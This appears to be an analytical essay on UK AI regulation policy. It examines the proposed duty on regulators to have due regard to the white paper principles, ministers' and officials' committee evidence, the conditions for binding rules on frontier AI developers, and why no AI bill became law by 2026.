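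The £10 million for regulators was part of a package worth more than £100 million, of which £80 million was for nine research hubs. Shared equally among 90 regulators, £10 million is about £110,000 each, enough for perhaps one or two specialists for a year. The government could instead give more to those with the least expertise, and even a few hundred thousand pounds would make a difference to a body like the EHRC. But regulators need to pay specialists every year. Birtwistle had told the Lords committee that regulators in fields such as aviation and medicines each cost tens of millions of pounds a year, and he thought this was the right scale for AI too.

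Funding was already a worry at techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December, according to Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024). In its final report the following May, the Commons Committee welcomed the £10 million but called it clearly insufficient, especially compared with the UK revenues of the leading AI developers.

Regulators still needed central support after the 2024 election. Baroness Healy, a Labour member of the committee behind the report, called for it in a Lords debate that November, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). An effective central team could also have told Narayan whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their powers before MPs asked him about this in February 2026.

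After the first round of regulators' AI plans in spring 2024, ministers wrote to 19 regulators, still only about a fifth of the total.

In July 2026 the government abolished DSIT. Holden had wanted an independent central function partly so that it could continue through changes to departments, ministers and their briefs. The team DSIT built had no legal basis of its own, so whoever took over its work could shrink or close the team.

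## Did the UK need a law specific to AI?

MPs and ministers used "an AI bill" to mean either a short law requiring regulators to have due regard to the white paper's five principles or a law on the companies that develop frontier AI. The UK could manage without the first, though it would have had few drawbacks and the government itself had proposed it. The case for the second was stronger, and the government itself set out much of that case in February 2024. Neither has become law. Munby did not argue against either, although she sat beside the minister who explained why they had to wait.

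### What the duty would have required

A duty to have due regard to something is a duty to consider it properly. The best-known British example is the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. If someone challenges a decision, the court asks whether the body seriously considered the matter, not whether the judge would have decided differently.

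The AI version would have been similar. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), regulators would have to show that they had taken account of the principles, but could decide that a principle needed no action in their field. If Ofqual were writing rules on software that marks exams, for example, it would have to consider whether pupils could find out how the software reached a grade, but it could conclude that the existing appeals process was enough. If it ignored the question, a pupil could ask a court to make it reconsider.

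The duty would not have bound any company or given regulators new powers or staff, and it would have had no effect in fields without a regulator.

The white paper reports that some regulators worried they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles. A regulator can do only what its legislation allows, so a firm might challenge one that relied on the principles. A legal duty to consider them would have removed that doubt. It would also have made it harder for a busy regulator to keep postponing work on AI.

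The government did attach a condition. If its monitoring showed that the principles were working without a duty, it would not introduce one.

### Clark's questions and Donelan's answers

Donelan gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee several reasons for not having a bill that session. She said no country fully understood the risks. Legislating took about a year on average, and the next set of models would arrive within six months. The government had already secured an agreement at Bletchley Park on testing models before release, and had an institute ready to do the testing.

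These were reasons for not rushing a law on frontier AI, but Clark was asking about a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. He asked how a one-clause bill imposing that duty would stifle innovation. Donelan said that regulators had to follow legislation anyway and that the principles were "just a starting point". When Clark asked what the problem would be with regulators having regard to the government's own principles, she said this was only one aspect of what people might want in a law. Clark pointed out that the government had said this aspect would be needed, and she replied that a one-clause bill on it alone would be "very peculiar".

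Clark called this "instructive" because she seemed to have a broader bill in mind than the one in the white paper. Donelan would not say what the bill might contain or when it might come.

Munby's point about poorly understood risks is a good reason to be careful with detailed rules for frontier models, because these could be out of date within a year, but it does little to justify delaying the duty. The government had already asked regulators to apply the principles, and the duty would have let them decide how. If ministers expected to revise the principles, the bill could have referred to whichever version was current.

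The point about time is also weak. A year is an average, and Parliament can pass a short bill much faster. Even for frontier AI, if new models are always six months away and a law always takes a year, the argument implies that there is never a good time to start. Two months later, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute took the same facts as a reason to begin. In PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*, he says that a law would take a year or longer, and that systems like ChatGPT had gone from niche research to mass use in about that time.

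Donelan had a stronger case when she called a one-clause bill peculiar. Parliamentary time is scarce, and MPs and peers would probably have tried to add their own clauses on deepfakes, copyright and much else. A year later, her successor Peter Kyle complained to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that peers had just tabled 230 amendments to his data bill, although that was a far bigger bill.

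But Clark pointed out that the one-clause idea was not his own. Donelan replied that the white paper did not promise to introduce the duty within that Parliament, or in isolation. Clark quoted the wording, "when parliamentary time allows", and she agreed. She was right about the text, but ministers use that phrase to announce a law without committing to a date, and Clark was entitled to ask whether they still intended to introduce it.

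Donelan did not use her best defence, which was to cite the condition in the white paper and say that the government wanted to see whether the principles worked without a law. That would have raised an awkward question about who was checking, because DSIT had not yet set up most of its central functions. It did not promise to consult on a plan for monitoring the framework until February 2024.

Some of the Committee were happy to wait. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, told Donelan he was pleased that the King's Speech had contained no AI bill. He complained that everyone was saying "legislate" but nobody could tell him what the law should do. That was fair of the general debate about AI, but not of the duty, whose content the government had already published.

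### What Munby contributed

During this exchange, Munby only offered to talk about the department's work with regulators, and Clark asked her to save that for later. Donelan made the arguments about uncertain risks, the time needed to legislate and the oddness of a one-clause bill.

Munby talked about regulators' powers and did not directly address whether the UK needed a law specific to AI. She said that if the department could clearly identify gaps, "of course we would act on them", but she did not say how. Giving a regulator a new power usually takes legislation, so she was presumably not ruling it out, but acting could also mean providing guidance or money.

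The duty would have required regulators to consider the principles, so Munby's claim that they mostly had the powers they needed is not really an argument against it. A regulator with ample powers may need only prompting to use them on AI, which the duty would have provided.

Her argument is harder to reconcile with some regulators' doubts about whether they could lawfully consider the principles. These regulators had described a specific legal gap, and the government had published their account nine months before she spoke. She did not mention them, though they may have been among those she said had changed their minds as they learned more.

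### The government's case for binding rules

The government set out its next position in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which responded to the consultation's 409 written submissions. Most of those who answered the question on the duty agreed that it would strengthen regulators' mandates while leaving them flexibility. Nearly a quarter said that regulators would need more resources to carry it out, and around a third wanted further legal measures, such as wider powers to investigate.

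The government welcomed this support but delayed the duty, because it thought that not having one offered "critical adaptability" for now. It still expected to introduce the duty after a trial period. It would first look at the regulators' AI plans, due that April, and review their powers.

The government changed its position much more on frontier AI, which it now called "highly capable general-purpose AI". It said that no single regulator's remit covered these models and that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules on their developers, as Birtwistle had warned in 2023. It also accepted that competition between developers might not serve the public, and that voluntary agreements would be harder to manage as more companies built powerful models.

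It illustrated this with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. The supplier had built the tool on a foundation model that a foreign company had trained on biased employment records. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, though it had the least control over the fault.

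This came eight weeks after Munby told MPs that regulators typically had the legislation they needed. The government still thought it best to regulate most AI by its use, so this was an exception to her argument. But it was a large exception, because developers can build a lot of ordinary software on the same few models.

The government proposed to identify the most powerful models by the computing power used to train them and by tests of what they could do. Their developers might then have to disclose information about training data, manage risks or meet standards of corporate governance. But it would legislate only if several conditions held:

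- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and it had found a targeted way to reduce the risks.
- It was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.
- Binding rules would reduce the risks significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition.

Each condition is reasonable, but together they are hard to meet. To tell whether voluntary measures were failing, the government needed to know what was happening inside the companies. It depended largely on their cooperation to find out, and a company that was cutting corners would be the least likely to volunteer evidence of it.

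Birtwistle objected to waiting for companies to stop cooperating or for "a Post Office-style scandal", a reference to the faulty accounting software that led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran British post offices. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson, told PoliticsHome that the regulators had "no teeth" because firms did not have to follow their guidance. That criticism goes too far, since guidance often explains a law that firms must obey, such as data protection law. It is more accurate for developers of general-purpose models, because fewer of those laws clearly apply to them.

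Clark was more relaxed than he had been in December. He thought the EU was legislating before it knew what legislation it needed. He said the UK should speed up if companies ignored their regulators or if a gap in regulators' powers emerged. Munby had told him almost the same thing about a gap in powers.

### The Committee's final advice

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also softened its position. In August 2023 it had wanted a bill in the next session, and had cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an example of an approach that is hard to depart from once established.

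By May 2024 the Committee was recommending legislation only if the current approach seemed insufficient. According to Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable*, the Committee also wanted the government to learn from other countries' laws and to clarify who was liable for harmful uses of AI.

The change of timing made little practical difference, because an election was weeks away and any bill would be left to the next government. The point about liability was more important. Liability is the problem in the Count Your Pennies example, and a duty on regulators to consider principles would not have solved it. Ms Smith's case depends on which company the law holds responsible, and only Parliament or the courts can change that.

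### Labour's plan for frontier AI

In opposition, Labour had criticised the Conservatives for having no plan to legislate. On 3 December 2024 Kyle, now in charge of DSIT, sat next to Munby and told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the government would give legal force to the voluntary code that frontier companies had accepted. It would also make the AI Safety Institute an arm's-length body, so that no minister, "including me", could interfere with its work.

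Kyle said that nobody could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code. To reassure the companies, he also said he would "merely" put the code into law, without changing what it required.

Turning "the voluntary code" into law would have been harder than Kyle made it sound. He later corrected the transcript to say that he meant the commitments agreed at the AI safety summits. A company can promise in general terms to cooperate with testing, but a law has to specify which models it covers, what access the testers get, and what happens if the company refuses or the model fails. Settling those questions would almost certainly have changed what companies had to do.

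The plan left everyday uses of AI to existing regulators. Neither Kyle nor Donelan wanted a law that tried to name every possible use. When the Labour MP Allison Gardner raised concerns about what happened after release, Kyle told her that regulators were responsible once a product was in use. She replied that in healthcare one regulator deals with the development of a medical device and another with the service that uses it, and that problems can be missed at the handover between them. The chair suggested that Kyle write to the Committee about this. The duty to have due regard would at least have required both regulators to consider the same principles, but it would not have settled which was in charge.

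Ministers repeated the promise of binding rules the following month, in their formal reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

### Munby on voluntary standards

On 30 January 2025, Munby again discussed whether rules should be compulsory, while giving evidence to the Public Accounts Committee on the government's own use of AI. She said that public bodies and private firms faced many of the same problems, such as how to use AI fairly and openly. She argued that the government should therefore set a standard that helped the private sector, but that this did "not always mean making that standard compulsory".

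This was a modest claim, because "not always" still allows for compulsion in many cases, and she was not talking about frontier models. By then she was also speaking for ministers who had promised a law on those models, so it would be a mistake to read the remark as opposition to one.

Munby was stricter about the government's own use of AI. She said that besides providing guidance, which she called the carrot, officials had strengthened "the stick", the controls on departments' spending. Proposals for high-risk AI, such as systems that help make decisions, now faced outside challenge before a department could spend the money. The centre of government can require this challenge without an AI law because it can refuse to approve a department's spending, but it cannot block a private company's spending in the same way.

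Departments had to publish records of the algorithms they used in decisions, but in another exchange that day the Labour MP Luke Charters pointed out that there were only 33, against hundreds of government AI contracts. Munby agreed that there needed to be more, said about 20 were due in February, and explained that the requirement was fairly new. If the government was this slow to follow its own rule, a law on companies would need someone to enforce it.

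Munby supported legislation on one subject, automated decisions. Asked about public trust, she said that "getting the law right" on these decisions was important, and pointed to the data bill's provisions for challenging them. She did not mention that the bill would also allow more of them.

In the final minute, the chair asked how the government could keep legal frameworks up to date. Munby said keeping them up to date was "a real challenge". She mentioned a consultation on copyright and recommended the passage on agile policy-making in the AI white paper published "before the election".

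### What became of the bill

Kyle's plan has not become law. By December 2025 ministers were stressing that AI was already regulated, and in early 2026 the renamed AI Security Institute still relied on companies to submit their models voluntarily.

Parliament's committees have continued to ask for more regulation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill in September 2026, two months after the government abolished DSIT, the department that had proposed both laws. That November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that a power to access models was missing. Kyle's law might well have provided it, depending on how ministers wrote the law.

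Ministers have changed the law one piece at a time. They used the 2025 data Act to rewrite the rules on automated decisions, and they sought powers to bring more chatbots under online safety law. This is a reasonable way to deal with a gap in an existing Act, and it is close to what Munby said the department would do. It is much less suited to regulating frontier developers, because there is no Act on frontier models to amend.
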